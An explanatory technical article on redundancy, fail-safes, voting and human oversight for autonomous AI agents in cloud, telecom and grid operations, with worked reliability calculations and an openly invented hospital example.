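# Redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight for autonomous AI agents in critical operations

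## What do duplicate agents, fail-safes and human overseers each protect against?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Companies now use such agents in cloud data centres, mobile networks and electricity grid planning. These are critical operations, meaning work whose interruption or error can cause injury, large financial loss or the loss of an essential service. Engineers usually propose three safeguards for agents in these operations: duplicate agents, so that work continues if one fails; fail-safes, which stop an agent or undo its actions; and human overseers, who can approve, interrupt or reverse its actions. These safeguards protect against different failures, so an operator who relies on one in place of another is unknowingly unprotected against some failures.

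### The basic terms

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions), the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Running a second copy of the model in the same harness and on the same data duplicates only the model, so a faulty data feed or a badly set permission affects both copies.

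Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that the system keeps working if one fails. Failover is the switch from a failed component to its backup. A backup kept waiting for this switch is called a standby. A hot standby runs in parallel with the main component, a warm standby receives updates from time to time, and a cold standby must first start up. Duplicates can also work by voting, where several agents do the same task and the operator acts on the answer most of them give. Both arrangements are vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which a shared cause makes several redundant components fail at once.

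A fail-safe design leaves the system in a harmless state, called the safe state, when something fails. For example, a railway signal turns red when it loses power. Some systems have no safe state because stopping would itself do harm. Aircraft flight controls, for instance, must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure.

The remaining terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without routine intervention, within limits that people set beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these arrangements to tasks in critical infrastructure. They place millisecond load balancing in electricity grids out of the loop, because people are too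 slow for it, and predictive maintenance on the loop. They place restoring and reconfiguring a service in the loop, because errors there may cause major physical or social harm. For crises they add "human in command", where people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works only within them. One operation can use several of these arrangements at once.

### Stopping and acting wrongly

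An agent can fail to do its work because its process crashes, it loses its network connection, the company that hosts the model has an outage, or it hangs on one step. It can also fail while running normally, if it draws a wrong diagnosis from the logs and carries out a repair that makes matters worse. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar distinction between errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, and errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents in network and IT operations, identifies errors of commission as the new danger. Once an agent can restart or reconfigure equipment, the failure to worry about is the "wrong change at the wrong time".

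An agent that stops responding is easier to detect than one that takes a wrong action, because a timer is enough to detect it, without any way of determining the right action. The agent sends a short signal (a heartbeat) every few seconds or has to reply within a set time. If the signal or reply does not arrive, the backup takes over or an alarm goes off. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of agents that share the work of repairing a large cloud network. If one of them does not respond in time, the coordinating software passes the incident to human operators. The software also saves the state of each agent's reasoning at key points, so that work can resume after a brief failure.

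Now suppose the agent has misread the logs and is restarting healthy servers. It still sends every heartbeat and replies on time, so nothing triggers the failover. Forcing the switch by hand may not help much either. A hot standby with the same model and data may well have reached the same diagnosis, and a warm standby that resumes from the saved state inherits the wrong diagnosis. Switching agents also doesn't undo the damage already done to the servers. Malik's agents do escalate to people when their own estimate of confidence falls below a threshold, but this doesn't catch mistakes the agents make confidently.

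Catching a wrong action requires comparing its result with a standard outside the agent's own account. In Malik's design, a separate verification agent runs health checks after each repair, compares the state of the device with the expected outcome, watches for a relapse over a set period and rolls the change back if the checks fail. The waiting period matters because a repair can hide a fault temporarily. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), Zhao, Qian and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release slowly fills the memory. Restarting the service makes it fast again for a while but doesn't fix the fault, so a check made one minute after the restart would pass.

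An agent that is running but overlooks a fault does not fit neatly under either failing to act or acting wrongly. The effect is an omission, since nobody repairs the fault, but the agent's heartbeat continues and there is no change to roll back. When choosing safeguards, this case belongs with acting wrongly because failover does not detect it.

| Safeguard | The agent stops | The agent keeps running and acts wrongly |
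|---|---|---|
| Standby with failover | Resumes the work after a delay | Nothing triggers it |
| Voting among several agents | The others carry on, if enough remain | Helps if most of the others avoid the same mistake |
| Automatic stop into a safe state | Keeps a half-finished repair from doing harm | Prevents further damage, once something has detected the error |
| Independent checks with rollback | Can undo a half-finished repair | Undoes the damage, if the check detects it and the action is reversible |
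| Limits on what the agent may touch | No effect | Caps the damage from any one action |
| Human in the loop | No effect: no request for approval arrives | Blocks the action, if the person recognises the mistake |
| Human on the loop | The person can take over, if present and able to do the work | The person can interrupt, if they notice in time |

Four of the seven entries in the right-hand column are conditional, and the conditions about people are easy to overlook. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The safeguards also interact. An automatic stop can halt an agent that is acting wrongly, but this is an improvement only where stopping does no harm. Where stopping does harm, the operator also needs a standby that will not repeat the mistake.

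### What agents may do alone in 2026

Most of the systems in the research literature only advise or investigate. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for running online services and classed each by what its evaluation had shown it doing, rather than by what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice for a person to judge and carry out. Six investigated on their own but could only read data. Two could make changes, within a restricted set of actions, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation.

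Some commercial cloud products give agents more autonomy. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that starts investigating by itself when an incident comes in and proposes a plan for fixing it. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also carry out the fix. It runs read-only commands immediately, and for infrastructure changes the customer chooses between Review mode, in which an administrator must approve each change, and Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, yet it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. Even in Review mode, approval covers only infrastructure changes, and the agent can send emails or post messages without it.

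Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, describes the agent with the widest authority, in a system running at an unnamed cloud provider. At the fourth of the system's five levels of autonomy, the agent repairs approved categories of incident with no human involvement. The system blocks any action that could affect too many devices or customers and refers it to a person. It also refers incidents unlike the known patterns. If failures accumulate in one category, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents alone, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve a needless repair, none with an effect that customers could see. He gives no counts, so the number of needless repairs is unknown, and there was no controlled comparison.

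People who do this work tend to want less autonomy than that. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of developers about the AI systems they want, respondents on infrastructure and operations insisted on human approval before any AI changed a production system. They ruled out even autonomous rollbacks, which Malik's system performs. Their objection is reasonable, because a rollback is also a change and can be the wrong one.

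Electricity control rooms give agents less direct control over equipment. The California ISO runs the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes agents that analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies, while another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers keep final authority over the requests. This is a vendor's account, since Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, but the California ISO also described a pilot with OATI in its review of 2025. Reviewers would notice if the agents stopped, because there would be no report in the morning, but a report missing one important flag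 would look normal. Khuhro recounts an industry panel where practitioners discussed this problem and proposed benchmarking the agents against classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents a research design for transmission control rooms in which software limits the language model to selecting tools and explaining results. Conventional programs do all the calculation, and no action with side effects runs without the operator's approval. Approving individual actions does not prevent every grid problem, since performance can decline even when no single system has failed. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of grid simulations in which researchers gave AI to more and more of the operators. Overall performance began to slip, and the operators without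 AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

Telecom companies differ in how much they let agents do without human approval. RCR Wireless' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026) reports that an agent at O2 Telefónica in Germany suggests diagnostic steps and possible solutions to engineers. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) introduces a more autonomous agent, the RAN Guardian, which searches public sources for upcoming events, estimates whether nearby antennas can carry the traffic, and then reallocates network resources or changes configurations by itself. Deutsche Telekom says the agent triggered over 100 such actions at Christmas markets in its first month. The company's announcement mentions no action that requires human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen would require approval for reconfiguring a service when an error could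 have serious consequences. It is debatable whether an error at a crowded Christmas market would be that serious, but mobile networks also carry emergency calls.

### An invented example: the hospital records agent

This example and its numbers are invented to make the calculations concrete. A hospital keeps its patient records on forty servers. An agent watches the servers day and night and repairs their faults, about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

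The hospital agent's permissions follow a pattern from *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), in which low-risk, reversible repairs may run automatically, medium-risk repairs need one approval, and anything that involves deleting data always needs a person. The agent may restart a program or move work between servers on its own. It needs an engineer's approval to switch from the main database to its copy. It may only recommend restoring the records from a backup, because that would overwrite whatever doctors have entered since the backup was made.

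If the records go down, the wards can work from a read-only copy for 15 minutes before it is too old to rely on for drug doses. Those 15 minutes are the time to harm for a wrong repair that takes the records offline, meaning the time between an agent's wrong action and the point after which nobody can prevent the damage. At night, the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to reach a console.

This agent is fail-safe only as long as nothing else breaks. The servers keep running when it stops, but the records service has to be fail-operational. If a fault takes the records down at night while the agent is stopped, the engineer arrives 15 minutes too late.

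Suppose the agent is down 1% of the time and gets 2% of its repairs wrong. If faults arrive evenly over the year, about 10 of the 1,000 occur while it is down, and it mishandles 19.8 of the other 990 on average. Now add an ideal backup that takes over instantly, is never down at the same time as the main agent, and has the same 2% error rate. The backup handles the 10 faults that would have waited for an engineer, so the yearly total of faults that go unrepaired or get a wrong repair falls from about 30 to 20. Wrong repairs rise slightly, from 19.8 to 20, because the backup gets 2% of those 10 faults wrong on average.

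## How does a backup agent take over, and how much reliability does it add?

Unlike the backup in the hospital example, a real backup does not take over instantly and can be down at the same time as the main agent. Before it can act, the system has to detect that the main agent has stopped, make sure that the main agent cannot start acting again, and work out which actions it had already taken. Each of these steps takes time and can go wrong, so the benefit of a second agent depends heavily on how well the handover works.

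### A failover, step by step

Suppose the hospital keeps a warm standby, again with invented timings. The software around the main agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds. Because networks sometimes drop messages, the standby takes over only after three heartbeats in a row are missing. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, a threshold of two would cause about 315 needless failovers a year, and a threshold of three about 3. A higher threshold would prevent nearly all of those, but it would leave the servers unattended for longer after a real crash.

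A main agent that goes silent may still be running. If it has lost its connection to the standby but can still reach the servers, and the standby takes over, both agents will repair the same fault at once, a failure called split brain. To prevent this, a separate coordinating service grants a lease, which is an exclusive right to act that expires unless the holder renews it. The hospital's lease lasts 30 seconds, and the main agent renews it with each heartbeat. The coordinating service gives the standby a lease only after the old one has expired.

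A lease alone does not stop the main agent from acting after the standby has taken over. For example, the main agent might check its lease, send the logs to the model and wait 40 seconds for the answer. During the wait, its lease expires and the standby takes over. When the answer arrives, the main agent sends its command to the servers, relying on a lease check that is now out of date.

A fencing token lets servers reject late commands from a main agent that its standby has replaced. The coordinating service numbers the leases in order, each agent attaches its lease number to every command, and the servers reject any command whose number is lower than the highest they have received. If the main agent held lease 7 and the standby holds lease 8, the servers reject the main agent's late command. A server can do this only after it has received the number 8, so the standby should send that number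 to every server before doing anything else. Many tools that agents use, such as email, cannot check lease numbers. An operator can route commands to these tools through a gateway that checks the numbers, but the gateway cannot recall a command it has already let through.

The standby then loads the last checkpoint, a saved record of the work in progress. This record has to match what happened, and the surest way to ensure that is to save each change and the note of it together, so that both take effect or neither does. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on web agents, includes instructions under which agents work through tasks in batches and write each result to a database in the same transaction as the progress record, so a crash cannot leave a batch half-processed. But a database transaction cannot include a server restart, so the agent can only record what it is about to do, do it, and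 record the result. If it crashes between the two records, the standby cannot determine from the record whether the restart took place.

Repeating the command is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a memory limit to 64 gigabytes is idempotent, but making a payment or restarting a server is not, since a second restart interrupts the wards again. For actions that are not idempotent, the agent attaches an idempotency key, a unique label such as "incident 512, step 3". The receiving system stores each label with the result of the action. If the same label arrives again, the system returns the stored result without repeating the action.

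In the hospital, the lease runs out 30 seconds after the last heartbeat, and the standby might need another minute to load the checkpoint and inspect the servers. The handover would then take a minute and a half of the 15 minutes for which the wards can rely on their read-only copy. A cold standby that needed another 10 minutes to start would leave only three and a half minutes for the repair.

### What is harder with a language model

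A backup database can catch up by replaying the commands that the original received, because the same commands produce the same data. But a language model may propose different repairs when it receives the same logs twice, so to catch up, a backup agent has to reuse the main agent's recorded decisions instead of generating them again.

Idempotency keys can also fail when the standby makes a new plan. Say the main agent recorded "incident 512, step 3: move the records service to server 12", sent the command and crashed. If the standby plans the repair afresh, it may choose server 14. If it sends that command under a new key, both moves go ahead. If it reuses the old key, the receiving system returns the result of the first move, and the standby wrongly concludes that the service is on server 14. It is safer for the standby to settle every recorded intention by checking the servers before it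 plans anything new.

An agent's working state also consists largely of text: its instructions, the output of its tools and the model's reasoning so far. Some providers do not release the full reasoning, so a checkpoint may contain a plan without the reasons for it. Operators can hand over a summary, but it may omit why the agent ruled out an obvious repair. Handing over the complete text avoids this but also passes on any mistakes in it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lose track of a changing state during long chains of reasoning. Models made errors on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of those that followed an error. These figures come from continuous chains of reasoning, not handovers, but they are still a reason to compare a checkpoint with the servers' actual state before continuing from it.

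A standby can also misread the effects of a half-finished plan. For example, the main agent may have emptied a healthy server to test it, intending to move the work back afterwards. A standby that sees only the current state could mistake the idle server and its overloaded neighbour for a new fault. The checkpoint should therefore record how to complete or back out of each unfinished plan.

Some operators will want a standby that runs on another company's model, so that it keeps working when the first company has an outage. In practice, this standby is a different agent. Instructions tuned for one model may work less well with another, and a confidence threshold set for one may be too lax for the other. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that different models tended to fail on different steps of the same puzzle, so testing the main agent reveals little about where its standby will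 fail. The standby needs its own tests on the same incidents and a regular share of real work, so that the operator can find its weaknesses before an outage.

### When redundant automation overwrites itself

In October 2025, redundant automation at AWS set off a disruption that lasted more than 14 hours, as described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The automation was conventional software with no language model, but its design resembled a group of duplicate agents. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Customers reach it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and AWS's software constantly updates the DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner draws up plans for these records. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in separate data-centre zones. Each copy can apply the plans, so updates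 continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then met unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor then wrote its old plan over the newer one for DynamoDB's main regional address. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, and with it every address for the service in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from applying another plan, so having extra copies did not help at this point.

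Fencing addresses this kind of error. The Enactors already compared the ages of plans, but they did so at the start of the job instead of at the moment of writing. If the DNS system had rejected any plan older than the last one applied, the delayed write would have failed harmlessly. AWS promises to fix the race between the Enactors and add protections against incorrect plans, but gives no details of either.

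Engineers had to make the repair by hand. They took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. The recovery then overloaded another system. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each of them, and many of these leases had expired because renewing them depended on DynamoDB. Once DynamoDB was back, the software had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they could finish, which created still more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

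Automatic failover caused further trouble that morning. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to use new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. Health checks on these servers alternately failed and passed, so failover removed healthy capacity. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem holding account data then returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass this subsystem if its responses failed, but not if they were invalid.

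AWS has since disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it is fixed. It is also limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover and building tests for the recovery of its server leases. The limit is worth copying for agents, because a standby that suddenly finds half the hospital's servers unhealthy is more likely to be misreading their status than to be facing twenty simultaneous breakdowns.

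Operators also need a plan for when the main agent and the standby both fail. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures with clear triggers, stored where staff can read them when the agents' infrastructure is down. It suggests that staff talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. Its example triggers include an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and complete unavailability for 5 minutes. A trigger has to leave enough time for a person to arrive and do the work. No trigger can do that at the hospital at night, when the engineer is half an hour away.

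### How much availability a backup adds

The standard formula for redundant components assumes that they fail independently. If each agent is available for a share A of the time, all n agents are down together for a share (1 − A)ⁿ, so at least one is available for 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ. The hospital agent has A = 0.99, which means 87.6 hours of downtime a year. Adding a second such agent raises availability to 0.9999 and cuts downtime to 53 minutes a year, and a third cuts it to about half a minute. Actual downtime would be longer if the agents depend on the same model provider, because an outage there would stop them all.

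They also assume that the system always switches successfully to the backup when the main agent fails. Let c be the probability that the system detects a failure of the main agent and hands over correctly, which reliability engineers call coverage. With one backup, the work continues if the main agent is running, or if it is down but the switch succeeds and the backup is running. The availability is therefore A + c × A(1 − A), which equals the standard formula for two agents when c is 1. When c is 0.9, the availability is 0.99891, or 9.5 hours of downtime a year, eleven times as much as when c is 1.

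More backups would hardly help. The 10% of failures that go undetected account for 8.8 of the 9.5 hours of downtime, and adding backups does not help to detect them. The true downtime would probably be higher, since the calculation assumes that undetected failures last no longer than the others. An operator with one decent backup should therefore spend the next part of the budget on detection and on practising the switch.

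Switching to the backup also takes time. If each failure of the hospital agent lasts an hour on average, there are about 88 failures a year, and a 90-second handover each time adds more than two hours of downtime a year. That is over twice the 53 minutes when both agents are down.

### What voting adds

Voting is meant to reduce the number of wrong repairs, which failover leaves almost unchanged. Suppose three agents diagnose every fault independently, each is wrong with probability p, and software carries out the repair that at least two of them choose. The vote can go wrong if exactly two agents err, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, with probability p³, which adds up to 3p² − 2p³. For the hospital agent, p is 0.02 and the total is about 0.0012, so the 20 wrong repairs a year fall to roughly one.

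The formula slightly overstates the chance of failure because it counts two wrong answers as a failure even when they differ. If all three answers differ, there is no majority, and the software can refer the fault to a person. But voting is harmful when each agent is wrong more than half the time. At p = 0.6, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Voting also provides lower availability than failover because two of the three agents must be running to form a majority, whereas failover needs only one. The table compares the arrangements for the hospital, assuming independent failures and an instant switch.

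| Arrangement | Time per year without a working system | Wrong repairs per year |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.6 hours | 20 |
| Two agents, every failure detected | 53 minutes | 20 |
| Two agents, one failure in ten missed | 9.5 hours | 20 |
| Three agents, two must agree | 2.6 hours | about 1 |

If the hospital could afford three agents, it could follow the majority vote when all three are running and refer disagreements to an engineer when only two are. With one agent left, it would have to either act on that agent's decision alone or wait. Under the 15-minute limit, the better choice would be to act if the records are already offline and to wait if they are not.

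The agents must also answer separately for the formula to apply, because agents that discuss a fault first can persuade each other to make the same mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes general debate between agents from its mathematical model because debate messages are persuasive and sometimes confidently wrong.

### Why agreement can take four agents

Two-out-of-three voting needs a trustworthy program to collect one answer from each agent and count the votes. Without one, the agents must compare answers among themselves, and a faulty agent can send a different answer to each of the others. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the classical setting, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate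 f agents that may behave in any way, so it needs four to tolerate one faulty agent.

The reason is easiest to see when messages can be delayed. In a group of n agents with up to f faulty ones, no agent can wait for more than n − f answers, because the faulty agents may never reply. Two correct agents may therefore decide from different sets of n − f answers. To rule out contradictory decisions, these sets must share at least one correct agent. Any two such sets share at least n − 2f agents, but up to f of those may be faulty. So n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which means that n must be at least 3f + 1.

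With three agents, one of them faulty, each set contains two answers, and two sets may share only the faulty agent. That agent could tell one colleague to restart the database and the other to switch to the copy, and each colleague would count two votes for its own action. With four agents, one of them faulty, each set contains three answers, and any two sets share at least two agents. At least one of those shared agents is correct and has told both colleagues the same thing.

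If members can only stop, and never send false messages, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, which is why the services that grant leases often run on three or five machines. The same number is enough for voting when a trusted program counts the votes, and this is the simpler choice for most operators of agents. Byzantine agreement only ensures that the correct members take the same action. A group of four can tolerate only one faulty member, so agreement doesn't protect against all four agents misreading a log in the same way.

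### From one decision to a hundred

Agents usually need several steps to finish a job, and small error rates add up. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a single error ruins the result, the task has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of success. Two-out-of-three voting at each step, with independent errors, lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.0298% per step and raises the task's chance of success to about 97%.

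The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each complete the whole task and vote only on the final result, each has a 37% chance of being right, and the chance that at least two are right is 30%. Voting is then worse than using one agent, because each agent is more likely to be wrong than right when it votes. Errors in counting the votes also reduce reliability. If the program that counts them makes one error in 1,000 steps, the 97% drops to 88%.

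Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption behind the 37%. They argue that only 5% to 10% of the tokens (fragments of words) in a model's output depend on distant context, and that errors in the rest do little damage. They draw on earlier studies and report no experiment of their own, and a token is a much smaller unit than an agent's step. Still, the objection applies to agents to some extent. If errors mattered in only 10 of the 100 steps, the task would succeed 90% of the time without any voting. An operator can save money by voting on steps where a mistake matters, such as restarting a server, and not on steps where it usually only wastes time, such as searching the logs.

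### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of step-by-step voting. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved it with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

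MAKER uses a separate language model call for each move. Each call receives a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It gets no other history, so a long record of earlier moves cannot confuse the model. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk to the next peg in a fixed direction. Otherwise, the strategy is to make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

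The system keeps asking for answers to each step until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). The team chose k = 3, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves without an error if one answer in 1,000 is wrong. With k = 2, the chance is about 35%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. But the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

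MAKER also discards an answer before the vote if it is in the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. More importantly, discarding answers this way reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

The system completed the puzzle without an error. Because each step needed at least three answers, this took more than 3.1 million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. They projected that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but didn't use it because its hosting service was less reliably available than OpenAI's.

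The puzzle was well suited to voting. Each step has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, and a program can count votes by comparing the text. The model needs to know only the position of the disks and the previous move. The puzzle doesn't change while the votes come in, so the system can query the model as many times as necessary. The steps are also much alike, and the errors were largely random. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a variant of the puzzle and attributes the models' declining accuracy to an accumulation of small random errors, which voting is good at removing, rather than to a failure of reasoning.

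One step, however, took 18 rounds of voting. In the published samples, the wrong answers came from reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Two of them included the same illegal-looking move to repair the position, disk 13 onto that peg, but gave different results, so the system counted them as separate candidates. The right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail and that other applications may need better ways of making errors independent.

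Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, envisages such systems in hospitals, factories and government in its article *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). The experiment is far from such uses because, as Cognizant itself says, MAKER carries out a known plan, while an agent that repairs servers has to work out what is wrong. Two different repairs may also both be right, so a program cannot simply compare their wording. Meyerson and colleagues took a step towards such uses with a version in which agents also divide up the problem themselves. It scored 100% on multiplications of two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers.

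### Voting on less regular tasks

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies voting to business tasks by splitting each task into small actions and sending every action to several different models. It calculates that five agents with a 5% error rate each produce a wrong majority about 0.11% of the time, and that with up to 13 agents the rate falls to 3.4 errors per million actions. It also reports a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability across three business applications, which is exactly the ratio of 5% to 3.4 in a million. Confirming such a low error rate by counting errors would take millions of actions, and the calculated rates hold only if the models err independently.

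The clearest evidence on a less regular task comes from Pushkin and Abbé, who tested MAKER's voting rule on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n coloured pieces must swap places on a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and each model call made one move. With OpenAI's o4-mini model and a required lead of three votes, the system solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces a side and 16% with 12. The 12-a-side puzzle takes 168 moves, far fewer than the million MAKER completed.

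The cause was a few hard steps. o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it was wrong more than half the time on some of them. Typically it dropped one piece when copying out a long row of identical letters. Extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on such a step. If each answer is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right one in 23% of cases, and requiring a lead of ten does so in fewer than 2%. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work. The operator needs to know the error rate on the hardest steps, which is difficult to measure for an agent that meets new kinds of faults.

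Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, first samples several answers from the model for the next move. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among those the plans imply. Planning from the earlier position helps because a hard step is often easier to work out from there. LEAD solved every puzzle with 11 pieces a side, 56% of those with 12 and 76% of those with 13. With 12 pieces, it used more than four times as many tokens as simple voting.

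This method identifies a hard step by differences among the answers, but the answers to a hard step do not always differ. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer 17 times in a row so often that almost no run would have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers per step, from a pool generated in advance, before enough hard steps showed any disagreement.

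## Do duplicate agents make the same mistakes?

Voting works as calculated above only if the agents err independently, and the hard steps in the Checkers Jumping puzzle showed that they may not. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models, with a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

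### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

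Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students gave strikingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment leaves a reasonable doubt about whether professionals would have shared fewer mistakes, since 14 of the 26 programmers who described their background had not yet finished a first degree.

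### Why separate work produces shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can fail together. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. If an operator picks two versions at random and runs them on x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

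E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if versions fail independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice versions fail together more often than the standard formula predicts. Keeping the teams apart doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change how much the inputs differ in difficulty.

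The effect on voting can be large. Suppose three hospital agents vote on 1,000 faults a year and each is wrong on 2% of them overall. The cases in the table differ only in how the errors are spread.

| Where each agent's errors fall | Wrong repairs, one agent | Wrong repairs, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error on every fault | 20 | 1.2 |
| 20% chance on one fault in 10, none on the rest | 20 | 10.4 |
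| 50% chance on one fault in 25, none on the rest | 20 | 20 |
| 80% chance on one fault in 40, none on the rest | 20 | 22.4 |

An operator who knows only the 2% figure cannot tell which row applies. Like the voting formula in the previous section, the table slightly overstates how often votes fail, because it counts a vote as failed even when the wrong answers differ.

### One number for shared failures

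Nobody can measure the difficulty of every possible fault, so safety engineers often use a cruder description, the beta-factor model, which comes from the nuclear industry. It divides a component's failures into those that strike it alone and those from a cause that strikes all its duplicates at once. The fraction from shared causes is β. If each of two agents is down for a share q of the time, both are down for approximately

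βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The hospital agent has q = 1%. If a tenth of its downtime comes from shared causes, such as an outage at the company that hosts the model, then β = 0.1. Shared causes stop both agents for 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours. Their separate failures coincide for another 0.0081%, or 43 minutes. The hospital is without a working agent for about 9.5 hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if the agents fail independently. A third agent of the same kind would remove nearly all of the 43 minutes but would not reduce the 8.8 hours.

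Wrong repairs can be divided in the same way. With three voting agents, a 2% error rate and β = 0.1, shared errors cause two wrong repairs a year, and separate errors that happen to coincide cause about one more. With β = 0.5, the total is about ten a year.

For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from long records of past failures. AI agents have not been in service long enough for comparable records, and their β would not stay fixed. If a new model makes fewer random slips but keeps the misunderstandings it shares with other models, its β rises even though its error rate falls.

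### The experiment repeated with coding agents

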